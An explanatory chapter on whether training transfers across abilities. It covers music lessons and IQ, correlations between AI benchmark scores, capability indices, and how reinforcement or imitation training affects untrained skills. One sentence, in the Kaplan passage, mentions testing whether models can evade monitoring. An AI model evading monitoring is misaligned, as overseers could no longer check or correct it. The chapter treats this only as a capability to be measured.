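Unlike the experiments on listening, a trial of music lessons used a full battery of subtests. Glenn Schellenberg, who ran it, had long doubted claims that music education improves children's reasoning, mathematics or language, according to Undark's *Do Music Lessons Really Make Children Smarter?* (2019). In *Music Lessons Enhance IQ* (2004), he randomly assigned 144 six-year-olds in Toronto to 36 weeks of keyboard, singing or drama lessons, or to no lessons. The children took all 12 subtests of a standard intelligence test before and after, and the testers did not know which group each child was in.

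All four groups improved, probably because the children had started school. The two music groups gained an average of 7.0 IQ points, and the other two gained 4.3. The music groups gained more on 10 of the 12 subtests, all but arithmetic and general information, and their advantage was about the same across the test's four broad areas. This pattern is roughly what the equation predicts for a rise in general ability. The music groups also improved more on all five parts of a school achievement test, although none of those five differences was statistically significant on its own.

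Schellenberg's effect size of 0.35 makes the advantage look larger than it was, because he divided the advantage by the standard deviation of the children's gains. IQ scores on this test have a standard deviation of 15, so the 2.7 extra points are 0.18 standard deviations of IQ. If the whole advantage came through the general factor and all 12 subtests had loadings of 0.7, each subtest would have risen by about 0.13 standard deviations. A trial of this size could not reliably detect a change that small on any one subtest, so the evidence for a general gain depends on the pattern across all 12.

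The result of 10 out of 12 is weaker evidence than it would be if the subtests were independent, like coin tosses, because the same children took all of them. If the music groups happened to include more children who were going to improve a lot that year anyway, scores on many subtests would rise together. The overall difference was also only just significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.4 points. Ten of the 72 children in the music groups dropped out, compared with two of the 72 in the other groups, which could have raised the music average if the children who left were making the least progress.

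It is also unclear how much of the gain came from music itself. Average IQ rose from 102.6 to 108.7 in the keyboard group and from 102.6 to 107.7 in the drama group. The singing group gained more, rising from 103.8 to 111.4. Schellenberg combined the drama and no-lesson groups because their gains did not differ detectably, but this makes the comparison less strict than one with drama alone. He suggested that music lessons help because they are like school but enjoyable, and that chess or reading programs might do the same.

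Later evidence has been less encouraging. Sala and colleagues combined 36 samples of children and young adolescents and found that music training had an average benefit of 0.19 standard deviations on other cognitive and academic tests. In the 18 samples where the control group did another demanding activity, the average was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.15. A benefit at the top of that range would be worth about two IQ points.

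## What one AI benchmark score predicts about other abilities

Training on one task rarely makes people better at very different ones, but a stranger's score on one test still lets us estimate their other abilities. Such estimates are more accurate for AI models, because their scores on different tests are more strongly correlated than people's are.

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 language models on twelve tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) gives the average correlation between two of these tests as 0.73. The correlation between two subtests of a human intelligence test is about 0.5. Part of the difference arises because IQ tests compare people of the same age, while a sample of AI models may mix small, old models with large, new ones. Testing five-year-olds together with adults would raise the correlations in the same way, because vocabulary, arithmetic and paper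 folding all improve steeply with age. To find out what a score predicts among similar models, we first have to control for their size and age.

### Model size

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) compared the scores of 4,395 publicly available models on 19 subtests of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of varied language and logic puzzles. The models ranged in size from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, which are the numerical settings that training adjusts.

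The average correlation was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two subtests on the properties of items in a list. The lowest, 0.11, was between judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and working out who is telling the truth in a chain of claims. One score accounts for 86% of the variance in the other for the first pair, but only about 1% for the second. The average can therefore be a poor estimate of how closely any particular pair of abilities is related.

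Kearns then estimated the typical score for each model size and measured how far each model scored above or below it. These differences still had an average correlation of 0.48. A model that beats others of its size on one kind of puzzle will probably beat them on other kinds too, but the prediction is weaker.

In a factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtests share. Model size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that this general factor is a stand-in for model size and calls it "illusory".

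If larger models are better at every puzzle because of their size, then size explains their greater general ability but doesn't make it less real. Scores on other subtests also improve predictions beyond what size alone allows. Kearns hid one subtest at a time and tried to predict how models had done on it. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, and adding scores from the other 18 subtests cut this to 1.16.

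Kearns's main evidence is a second statistical model, in which the dominant factor splits into three that account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Unlike the first analysis, this one includes the AI models' size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. When Kearns kept the curve but left out size, the result was almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the factor seems to have split because of the curve rather than size.

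Patterns among ordinary models may not continue among the strongest ones. Kearns fitted the predictions to the lowest 80% of scores on each hidden subtest and then tested them on the top 20%. For the puzzles about who is telling the truth, the error was ten times as large at the top.

### Release date

Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The data came from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as how much it reasons before answering. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79.

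When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Release date accounted for about half of the variation between models on this factor (*R*² = 0.505).

The link with date matters because two things can rise together without having much to do with each other. Among schoolchildren of all ages, those with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabulary both grow with age. Coding and scientific knowledge could likewise rise together across AI models because companies work on both every year. Zhu notes that strong correlations are as consistent with this explanation as with a single underlying ability.

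Zhu therefore removed the part of each score that follows release date and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, so the benchmarks still had a lot in common. But the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so release date might explain anywhere from none to nearly half of the first factor's share. With only one configuration per model, the share started higher, at 90.2%, and fell by 24.1 points.

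Zhu had decided in advance that a drop of 15 points or more would count as confirming a large date effect. The observed drop was 0.1 points short of that threshold, which means little when the interval is so wide. Zhu also acknowledges that the threshold came from a misreading of Kearns's results.

The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are usually better. Someone choosing between a model from 2024 and one from 2026 should care about the whole difference. The adjusted figures are more useful for comparing two models that came out in the same month.

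### Why two tests of the same benchmarks disagreed

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks with several steps, such as professional assignments and banking procedures. Zhu tested in two ways whether these four measure an ability that the other eight do not.

In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the work benchmarks form a separate factor. Each dimension in the data has an *eigenvalue*, which measures how much of the total variance it accounts for. With twelve benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 12. The first was 9.53 and the second 0.91. To exclude patterns that could be due to chance, Zhu kept a dimension only if its eigenvalue was larger than the matching one in 95% of random datasets of the same size. The second dimension fell below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept only the first and found no separate factor for work. The result was the same after the adjustment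 for release date.

In the predictive test, Zhu hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of those eleven predicted the hidden scores well (*R*² = 0.771), and three factors predicted them slightly better (*R*² = 0.808). The improvement was statistically clear overall and for three of the four work benchmarks individually. So the average left out some information that helps prediction, even though the structural test had found only one dimension.

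The two results are compatible because the structural test is much harder to pass. The first dimension accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, leaving 2.47 for the other eleven. To pass, the second dimension would have needed 1.57 of those remaining units, or 64%, but it had 37%. A dimension of that size can easily be real and improve predictions a little, yet still fail the test. A sample of 96 is also small for finding factors, but large enough to detect a modest improvement in prediction.

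Several factors predicted scores better than one factor did with the two linear methods that Zhu tried, which fitted best, but worse with two methods based on decision trees. The advantage was at least as large for the eight other benchmarks as for the four work benchmarks. The twelve benchmarks therefore probably measure more than one thing, but there is little evidence that one of those things is a special ability for paid work.

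How the single number is made also matters. The successful one was a plain average of the other benchmarks, while the first of Zhu's three factors, used alone, had an *R*² of only 0.110. Zhu notes that the data did not determine this factor's direction well, so it should not be treated as a ready-made score for general ability.

Even generally good predictions were far off for some models. Google presented Gemini 3.1 Pro as "smarter" based on its puzzle score, but the model was among those that fell furthest short of their predicted scores on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks.

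### From one score to another

If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.79 and a model scores one standard deviation above average on the first, the best guess for the second is 0.79 standard deviations above average. The first score accounts for 0.79² = 62% of the variance in the second. The typical error is √(1 − 0.79²), or about 0.61 standard deviations, so a 95% range extends about 1.2 standard deviations either side of that guess.

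The model's second score could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 standard deviations below average to 2.0 above. There is about a 90% chance that it is above average, which makes one benchmark score quite informative. But it does not tell us whether the model is slightly or extremely good at the second task. (Zhu's 0.79 is an average of correlations between rankings. The example treats it as an ordinary correlation and assumes that scores follow a bell curve.)

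Most people want to compare two models, and then the size of the lead matters a great deal.

| Lead on one benchmark, in standard deviations | Expected lead on another | Chance of leading on the other at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 68% |
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 82% |
| 2.0 | 1.58 | 97% |

Even with correlations this high, a model with a narrow lead over another on one benchmark is only slightly more likely than not to lead on a second, but a model ahead by two standard deviations is very likely to.

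One benchmark score predicts another less well among models released at about the same time. If release date accounts for half of the differences in general ability and none of the differences specific to a benchmark, the correlation between two benchmarks falls from 0.79 to about 0.65 among models of the same date. One score then leaves 57% of the variance in the other unexplained. The correlation would be lower still among a handful of leading models with similar overall scores. This is why two of the best models can easily swap places from one benchmark to another, even though good models usually beat bad ones on both.

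Using more benchmarks helps, up to a point. If every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of exactly 0.79, the average of eleven would account for

11 × 0.79² / (1 + 10 × 0.79) = 77%

of the variance in the twelfth, which is also what Zhu found for the work benchmarks. The error range shrinks from 1.2 standard deviations to about 0.9. But in this simple case even a perfect measure of the general factor would account for only 79%. The remaining 21% is specific to the twelfth benchmark or due to error, and the only way to learn about it is to give the model that benchmark or one very like it.

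### Capability indices

A plain average works only if all the models have taken the same tests. In practice, companies stop reporting a benchmark once most models get nearly everything right, so an old model and a new one may have no test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by linking models through the tests that they share with others. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the equation

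score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores.

The original GPT-4 got a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 got 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with *D* = 2 and *a* = 3, the equation gives them scores of 23% and 88%. On a much easier one, with *D* = 0, they would score 99.2% and nearly 100%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of more than 60 points on the first benchmark and less than one point on the second. A jump in a single score can therefore depend as much on the difficulty of the questions as on the model.

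For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the index accounted for an average of 81% of the variance in scores. This is an easier test than Zhu's, because the index was calculated from those same scores.

A better test is whether the index predicts something outside it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete with a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models with a known time horizon and checked it on the rest. The index had an *R*² of 0.85. Individual benchmarks had a median of 0.62, and some, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, did worse than guessing the average. Six benchmarks beat the index, but none had more than 13 models to compare, so few that a high *R*² can easily be luck.

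The errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected given its capability. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than expected and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that companies aim for different strengths. They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found a second dimension in largely the same data and named it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

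The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes, just as an IQ depends on the choice of subtests. This collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any information about the models.

#### What a point means

The research group Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a different scale. In its data, one configuration of GPT-5 nano has an index of about 139 and solves 8% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. A configuration of GPT-5 mini has an index of about 142 and solves 19%. So a model about three points higher on the index can score more than twice as high on a benchmark.

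Epoch AI warns that only differences between models' index values are meaningful, not the values themselves. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that any existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. This objection doesn't affect claims that one model is more capable than another, but it does affect claims about speed, such as the finding in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best index score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. If a point at the top of the scale represents a smaller improvement than a point lower down, the real acceleration was smaller than it appears from the scores.

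#### One measure that stopped working

The abilities of AI models may rise together because of how the models are trained. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the many techniques for building them mostly harness one process, training a system to predict a very large body of text. Text covers law, chemistry, jokes and computer code, so a model that predicts it better should improve at many things at once. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes tracking progress by how well models make these predictions.

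Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its *pretraining loss*, which is lower when the predictions are better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But the loss doesn't measure what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which trains them to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants.

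According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than any of them but scores only 137. Ranking the four models by loss alone would put GPT-4.5 first, but it is third on the index.

Kaplan concludes that a low loss shows a model has at least a certain level of capability, but sets no upper limit. He would combine an index of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A good predictor can thus become much less useful when developers change how they build models, and the correlations between benchmarks could weaken for the same reason.

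### A broad rise in scores

So far, the general pattern has held up well among the most capable models. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark of very hard questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model answered 8% of the questions correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model could use tools, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but tools alone probably don't explain the 66-point rise.

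That rise was a sign of broad progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. AI also advanced outside benchmarks. In September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com, engineers using AI coding agents twice broke a record for factoring large numbers that had stood since 2020. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves posed in 1991.

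*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got the right final answer to 49. Nobody had published these problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Benchmark scores could also rise together if every company trained its models for the same well-known benchmarks, but companies cannot prepare in that way for an unpublished calculation or an unproved conjecture.

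These achievements come from different companies' models, so they do not show that any one model is equally good at everything. Still, we would expect them if benchmark gains were mostly general, but not if each company had only learned to pass particular tests.

### Models that may not fit the pattern

All these correlations describe models built in similar ways. Developers train them on a huge body of text, then use reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, aiming for a product that is useful for most things. Among these models, those that score high in one area usually score high in others, because the same methods and resources improve both.

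If a model has been tuned for one benchmark, its score there may be a poor guide to its other abilities, just as a person's paper-folding score is after a month of practice. The error range of 1.2 standard deviations does not account for this, because hardly any of the models Zhu used to calculate the correlation were tuned this way.

The prediction is therefore safest when developers had no special reason to work on the benchmark and the model is general-purpose, like those in the sample. If a company announces a large gain on a single benchmark, it helps to know whether it trained the model on similar tasks.

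## What training an AI system on one kind of task does to its other abilities

A correlation across models can't show what a company achieved by training its model for one benchmark. To find out, researchers test a model on a wide range of benchmarks, train it on one type of task, and then repeat all the tests. As a control, they take an exact copy of the original model and give it the same amount of training on other data. This control is a closer match than those in the brain-training experiments, which were other people who might have differed from the trained group in many ways.

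The control matters because almost any extra training can change a model's scores. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. All four kinds of training raised its score on a mathematics benchmark. Someone who had tried only puzzles might have concluded that puzzles are especially good for teaching mathematics. Scores on logic and puzzles hardly changed unless the model was trained on them, so some abilities are much easier than others to improve through training on other tasks.

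### The transfer ratio

The *transfer ratio* expresses how far a gain extends beyond the trained task:

transfer ratio = average gain on untrained tasks / gain on the trained task.

Both gains must be in the same units, such as percentage points. A ratio of 1 means the system improved as much on the untrained tasks, on average, as on the trained one. A ratio of 0 means its average score on the untrained tasks did not change, and a negative ratio means that score fell.

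In the block-stacking experiment by Ryu, Kim and Yang, the first model gained 74.2 points on block puzzles and 17.5 on MindCube, the spatial test with real scenes, but lost 1.4 on MMMU, the general visual test. The average gain on the two untrained tests is (17.5 − 1.4) / 2 = 8.05 points, so the transfer ratio is 8.05 / 74.2 = 0.11. If a control trained on unrelated images had gained an average of 3 points on those two tests and nothing on the blocks, only 5.05 points would be due to the block training, and the ratio would be 0.07.

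The ratio depends heavily on which untrained tests are included. It would be 0.24 with MindCube alone and −0.02 with MMMU alone. The ratio is also unstable when the gain on the trained task is small, because dividing by a number close to zero can produce almost any result.

### Spatial puzzles and games

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a mid-sized model that reads images and text, on two simple games. In Snake, the model had to steer a snake towards apples without crashing. In Rotation, it had to decide from two pictures whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The model saw no mathematics problems during this training, but its scores on several kinds of reasoning test rose.

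| Test | Before training | After training on both games |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation (trained) | 47.4% | 71.9% |
| Mathematics with pictures (three benchmarks) | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Geometry (two benchmarks) | 44.8% | 57.1% |
| Arithmetic about scenes of 3D blocks (two benchmarks) | 54.9% | 81.7% |
| College-level questions in many subjects (two benchmarks) | 45.7% | 47.7% |

The model's average on tests of general visual ability barely changed. Its score on reading documents fell from 95.7% to 92.7%, and it stopped scoring points in the Atari game Breakout, though its total score across seven Atari games nearly doubled.

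Scores on the four untrained groups of reasoning tests rose 11.0 points on average, which gives a transfer ratio of 11.0 / 24.5 = 0.45. This ratio is too high because Rotation has only two possible answers and the original model was just guessing. A model that gets 71.9% right on such a test probably solves about 44% of the questions and guesses the rest. Counting the gain on Rotation as 44 points lowers the ratio to 0.25.

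As a control, the researchers also trained a copy of the model on Snake but rewarded it for matching random moves instead of good ones. It averaged 49.4% on the mathematics, geometry and block tests, compared with 49.1% for the original model and 62.3% for the copy rewarded for good moves. So spending time on the game and getting used to the answer format weren't enough to produce the gain.

The evidence that training on games improves mathematics is weaker. The Snake prompts included hints written by another AI model, such as calculating distances on the grid to find the nearest apple. Snake training raised the average on the three mathematics benchmarks by 1.7 points with these hints and by only 0.3 without them. Most of the large gain on block scenes remained without the hints. But a model that another team had trained on mathematics problems gained almost as much on block scenes, 24.4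 points, so that gain may come from practice in reasoning rather than from games in particular.

Xie and colleagues also report that their model beat this mathematics-trained model by 28.7 points on geometry. The lead comes from one of the two geometry benchmarks, where mathematics training lowered the original model's score from 45.6% to 3.8%. A drop that large looks more like trouble with the answer format than a loss of geometry skill. On the other benchmark, the mathematics-trained model was slightly ahead.

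#### Comparisons with equal training

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, made a fairer comparison by training copies of the model Qwen3.5-4B by the same procedure on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems. They then tested the copies on 3,100 reasoning problems of other kinds. The original model scored 56.0%, the code-trained copy 59.0%, the mathematics-trained copy 62.3% and the game-trained copy 63.5%.

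Training on games added 7.4 points to the original model's score, only 1.2 more than training on mathematics did (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.0). The interval accounts for luck in the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs, so repeating the training could put mathematics ahead. The games also kept producing new situations, while the mathematics problems stayed the same, so variety may have helped as much as the games themselves. The changes on competition mathematics and on repairing real software were inconclusive.

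*Vero* (2026) comes closest to the ideal experiment. It divided visual tasks into six categories and trained copies of two models, each copy on 100,000 examples from a single category. It then tested every copy on all six categories and compared its results with those of a copy trained on 100,000 mixed examples.

Spatial training raised scores on science and mathematics questions by 3.5 points in one model and 6.6 in the other, but it lowered the first model's scores on finding and counting objects by 4.3 points. The mixed training raised scores in all six categories in both models, by 0.3 to 5.2 points.

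The length of the models' reasoning may explain this pattern. After training on each category, one of the models wrote an average of 1,983 words per spatial problem and 1,576 per science or mathematics problem, but only 125 when it had to find or count objects. Practice at long chains of reasoning could help with science questions and hurt performance on tasks that require looking carefully and answering quickly. The researchers suggest something similar but did not test it by holding the length constant.

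The largest losses in the experiment were on describing pictures and following instructions. In one of the models, training on any other category cut these scores by 16 to 36 points. A further run suggests that the model had mostly changed how it answers. After training on the other five categories with a fixed answer format, it answered everything tersely, and its score fell from 64.8 to 26.8. A different format and some written guidelines brought the score back up to 47.7, and adding open-ended questions to the training raised it to 70.6. A model's scores on a set of tests can therefore fall sharply because its way of answering has changed, even when it has not lost the abilities being tested.

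#### Transfer from one spatial task to another

Two studies found that spatial training helped with other spatial tasks. In *MultihopSpatial* (2026), a small model trained on one set of spatial questions improved on five other spatial benchmarks and in robot-control tests. In *Euclid's Gift* (2025), models from three families improved on four spatial benchmarks, including MindCube, after training on geometry problems.

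Other studies found less transfer. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) reports that training on one visual puzzle, such as a jigsaw, did not improve scores on other puzzles and sometimes lowered them. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on each of six kinds of task and tested them on all six. Training on geometry gave the smallest total improvement and lowered some scores. This result need not contradict *Euclid's Gift*, which tested whether geometry helps with other spatial tasks, because *Gym-V* also tested other kinds of task, such as algorithms. But the claim that "geometry transfers" is too vague to be useful.

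### Mathematics and code

Developers like to train models on mathematics because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared two ways of doing this, using the same problems and the same starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy by reinforcement and another by *imitation*, in which the model learns to reproduce worked answers written by a larger model.

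Both copies became much better at mathematics. The researchers also used four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage. The average score on these tests rose from 45.7% to 53.2% for the copy trained with reinforcement and fell to 21.1% for the copy trained with imitation. The researchers saw a similar difference among more than 20 models that other teams had released, although those models also differed in many other ways.

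Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index that divides the gain on other tasks by the gain on mathematics, using relative gains instead of percentage points. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as a gain of 100%, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts as only 20%. A single low starting score can therefore dominate the result. The original model scored 10.7% on a planning benchmark called ACPBench and the reinforcement copy scored 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% for the same original model on the same benchmark. Using that starting score would cut the index for other reasoning tasks from about 80% to about 14%.

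Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with more tests and a second starting model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. The table gives transfer ratios calculated from their published scores on four mathematics benchmarks and 14 others.

| Model and training on mathematics | Average gain in mathematics | Average change on the other 14 tests | Transfer ratio | Ratio without CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement | 12.1 | 3.4 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
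| Gemma, reinforcement | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| Qwen, imitation | 26.4 | −16.0 | −0.61 | −0.62 |
| Gemma, imitation | 2.4 | −26.0 | −11.1 | −10.3 |

The last column leaves out CoQA, which tests how well a model answers questions about a passage. After reinforcement, Qwen's CoQA score rose from 11.8 to 53.6, far more than any other score. CoQA compares the wording of each answer with a short reference answer, so the model may just have learned to give shorter answers. Without CoQA, reinforcement on mathematics barely changed Qwen's average score on tests of other abilities, and Gemma's fell slightly.

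The average change can be close to zero even when scores on individual tests change a lot. Qwen gained 5.9 points on a coding benchmark and 11.8 on ACPBench, but lost 8.2 on using software tools and 6.6 on following instructions.

After imitation, both models scored exactly 0% on HaluEval, which asks whether a text contains made-up information. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the models must have failed to answer in the form the test expects. Their score therefore doesn't show whether they can still spot a false statement.

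#### Where the gains reached

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 released models that had gone through reinforcement learning and compared each with the version before it. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in others.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular model because the results varied so widely. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own subjects, so they had no gain to transfer. The typical model lost a little outside its own subjects, but three models that each lost more than 20 points there account for the entire average loss. Without those three, the average would be a gain of 1.3 points, and that gain depends on one model that improved by 24 points.

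The researchers therefore also ran a controlled experiment. They trained a very small model on 40,000 mathematics problems, and it gained 3.1 points in mathematics while losing 1.8 elsewhere. The same method raised the mathematics scores of another model, Llama-3.2-3B, by 6.5 points and its other scores by 1.4. Hu and colleagues emphasise that mathematics scores rose about five points more than other scores in both models, and conclude that transfer is weak. But most people surely want to know whether a model's other abilities got better or worse, and they got worse in the first model (a transfer ratio of −0.58) and better in the second (0.22).

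Among the released models, training on either mathematics or coding also improved performance in the other. But models trained on mathematics, code or both did not improve on questions about law, finance and medicine, where the average change was −0.3 points. Solving an equation and writing a program both involve exact steps that build on each other, while a legal question may depend on knowing the law and weighing an ambiguous text.

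Results from Cheng and colleagues support the link between mathematics and code. They trained one copy of Qwen on mathematics alone and another, for the same number of steps, on mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems. The second copy did better on coding, as expected, but it also averaged 47.8% on the mathematics benchmarks, against 40.9% for the first. If other teams can reproduce this, it is a striking case of transfer, because some training on code raised mathematics scores more than the mathematics training it replaced.

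### Why rewards and worked answers have different effects

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it wrote itself, and training mostly changes how often it does things it could already do. Imitation pushes the model to copy someone else's answer word for word, along with its length, tone and layout. Those have little to do with mathematics, but copying them can make the model's answers to other questions worse.

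Cheng and colleagues make part of this explanation precise. In their mathematical model, an AI system first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement makes all the strategies that lead to correct answers more common, while keeping their proportions relative to one another the same. Imitation makes only the demonstrated strategies more common.

Suppose a model uses strategy A for 50% of problems, B for 30% and C for 20%, and that only A and B work in mathematics. In this simplified picture, long training with rewards on mathematics removes C from one copy of the model and raises A to 62.5% (50 / 80) and B to 37.5%. Training a second copy on a teacher's answers that always use A raises A to 100%. Both copies then get a new kind of task.

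| Strategy that the new task needs | Original model uses it | After reinforcement | After imitation of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| B | 30% | 37.5% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Imitation produces the largest gain if the strategy the teacher uses most suits the new task, and a complete loss if it doesn't. Reinforcement is safer but can also cause forgetting, as with C. The example shows that neither method has a fixed transfer ratio, because the result depends on what the new task requires.

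The real models behaved somewhat like this. Over 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before reinforcement and 2.66 afterwards. On one mathematics competition, its success rate with a single attempt rose from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 90% of the problems at least once, and the trained model only 83%. This suggests that training made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. On a puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training improved both success rates, so the pattern does not always hold.

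Other studies also favour reinforcement. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model with both methods, one after the other, to find examples that disprove mathematical statements, and reported that the benefit for four standard mathematics tests came from the reinforcement stage. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), reinforcement on mathematics preserved a more even mix of skills than imitation did, but its gains outside mathematics were limited. Xie and colleagues found that imitating good moves in Snake lowered geometry scores from 44.8% to 32.1%, while reinforcement on the same game raised them.

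Imitation can still be the better choice. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, it raised Qwen's mathematics scores by more than twice as much as reinforcement did, and it also helped more on graduate-level science questions. Some of the damage to other abilities may come from the learning rate, which sets how strongly each step of training changes the model and was 50 times as high in the imitation runs as in the reinforcement runs. The choice of teacher also mattered. Imitating a larger Qwen model lowered all 14 of Gemma's scores outside mathematics, but only ten of Qwen's.

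### What can cause a gain

The same rise in a benchmark score can have very different causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Cause | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| A skill that other tasks share | Test tasks that need the skill but look different |
| A shortcut that works only on this task | Change the task so that the shortcut gives wrong answers |
| Training data that resembles the test | Use another benchmark of the same ability, made by other people |
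| Better test conditions | Give the original model the same conditions |

The link between mathematics and code probably comes from a shared skill, since a model is unlikely to memorise the answers to a mathematics competition by training on coding problems.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that models trained on board games under one rule did well on new positions under that rule, but worse than before under the opposite rule. It was as if they were still trying to get three in a row in a game where that loses. The models had learned a shortcut, connecting certain patterns with winning instead of applying the rule in the question. When the training included both rules, the models also improved on games they had not been trained on.

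A model can improve at answering questions about pictures without seeing any during training. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the images during training and restored them for the test. The smaller model achieved about half of the gain from normal training, and the larger one nearly four-fifths. Much of the usual gain therefore did not come from learning to interpret images. It could have come from better reasoning or better guessing, and only better reasoning would be useful on other tasks.

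#### Data that resembles the test

Developers try to avoid training a model on the actual test questions, which is cheating, but a model can benefit in a similar way from new questions that follow the same pattern. VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial reasoning about videos, includes questions about how many objects of some kind are in a room. According to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), the correct answer to more than half of these counting questions is "2". A developer who uses the benchmark's templates to write thousands of new questions about other rooms will probably reproduce this pattern. A model trained on those questions can then score well by answering "2" whenever it is unsure.

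*Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) reports that two models, SpaceR-7B and VILASR-7B, gained 14.2 and 12.7 points on VSI-Bench, while scores on three other spatial benchmarks fell by as much as 7.7 points. The researchers attribute the gains to training data that closely resembled VSI-Bench.

Training on similar questions can be legitimate. A student who prepares for a driving test by driving is practicing the skill the test is meant to measure. If users will ask a model the kind of question in the benchmark, the gain is useful to them, provided that it doesn't depend on patterns like the "2". But it isn't evidence of better spatial reasoning in general.

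### Test conditions and the comparison with arousal

A score can also rise without any training. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol play Craftax, a long survival game. When they changed only how the game was presented, the model earned 0.3% of the possible reward from the game's usual text description, 3.7% from images, and 11.4% from a grid of symbols that worked like a map. It reached 15.8% with the map, more reasoning, and notes and guidance to support its memory. Each figure is an average of only five games, but the difference between 0.3% and 11.4% is too large to dismiss.

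This resembles the role of arousal in the Mozart studies, except that we know Sol's training had not changed. In both cases, a comparison is unfair if one side has better conditions, as when a company tests its new model with long reasoning and its old one without, or a psychologist compares Mozart with a relaxation tape.

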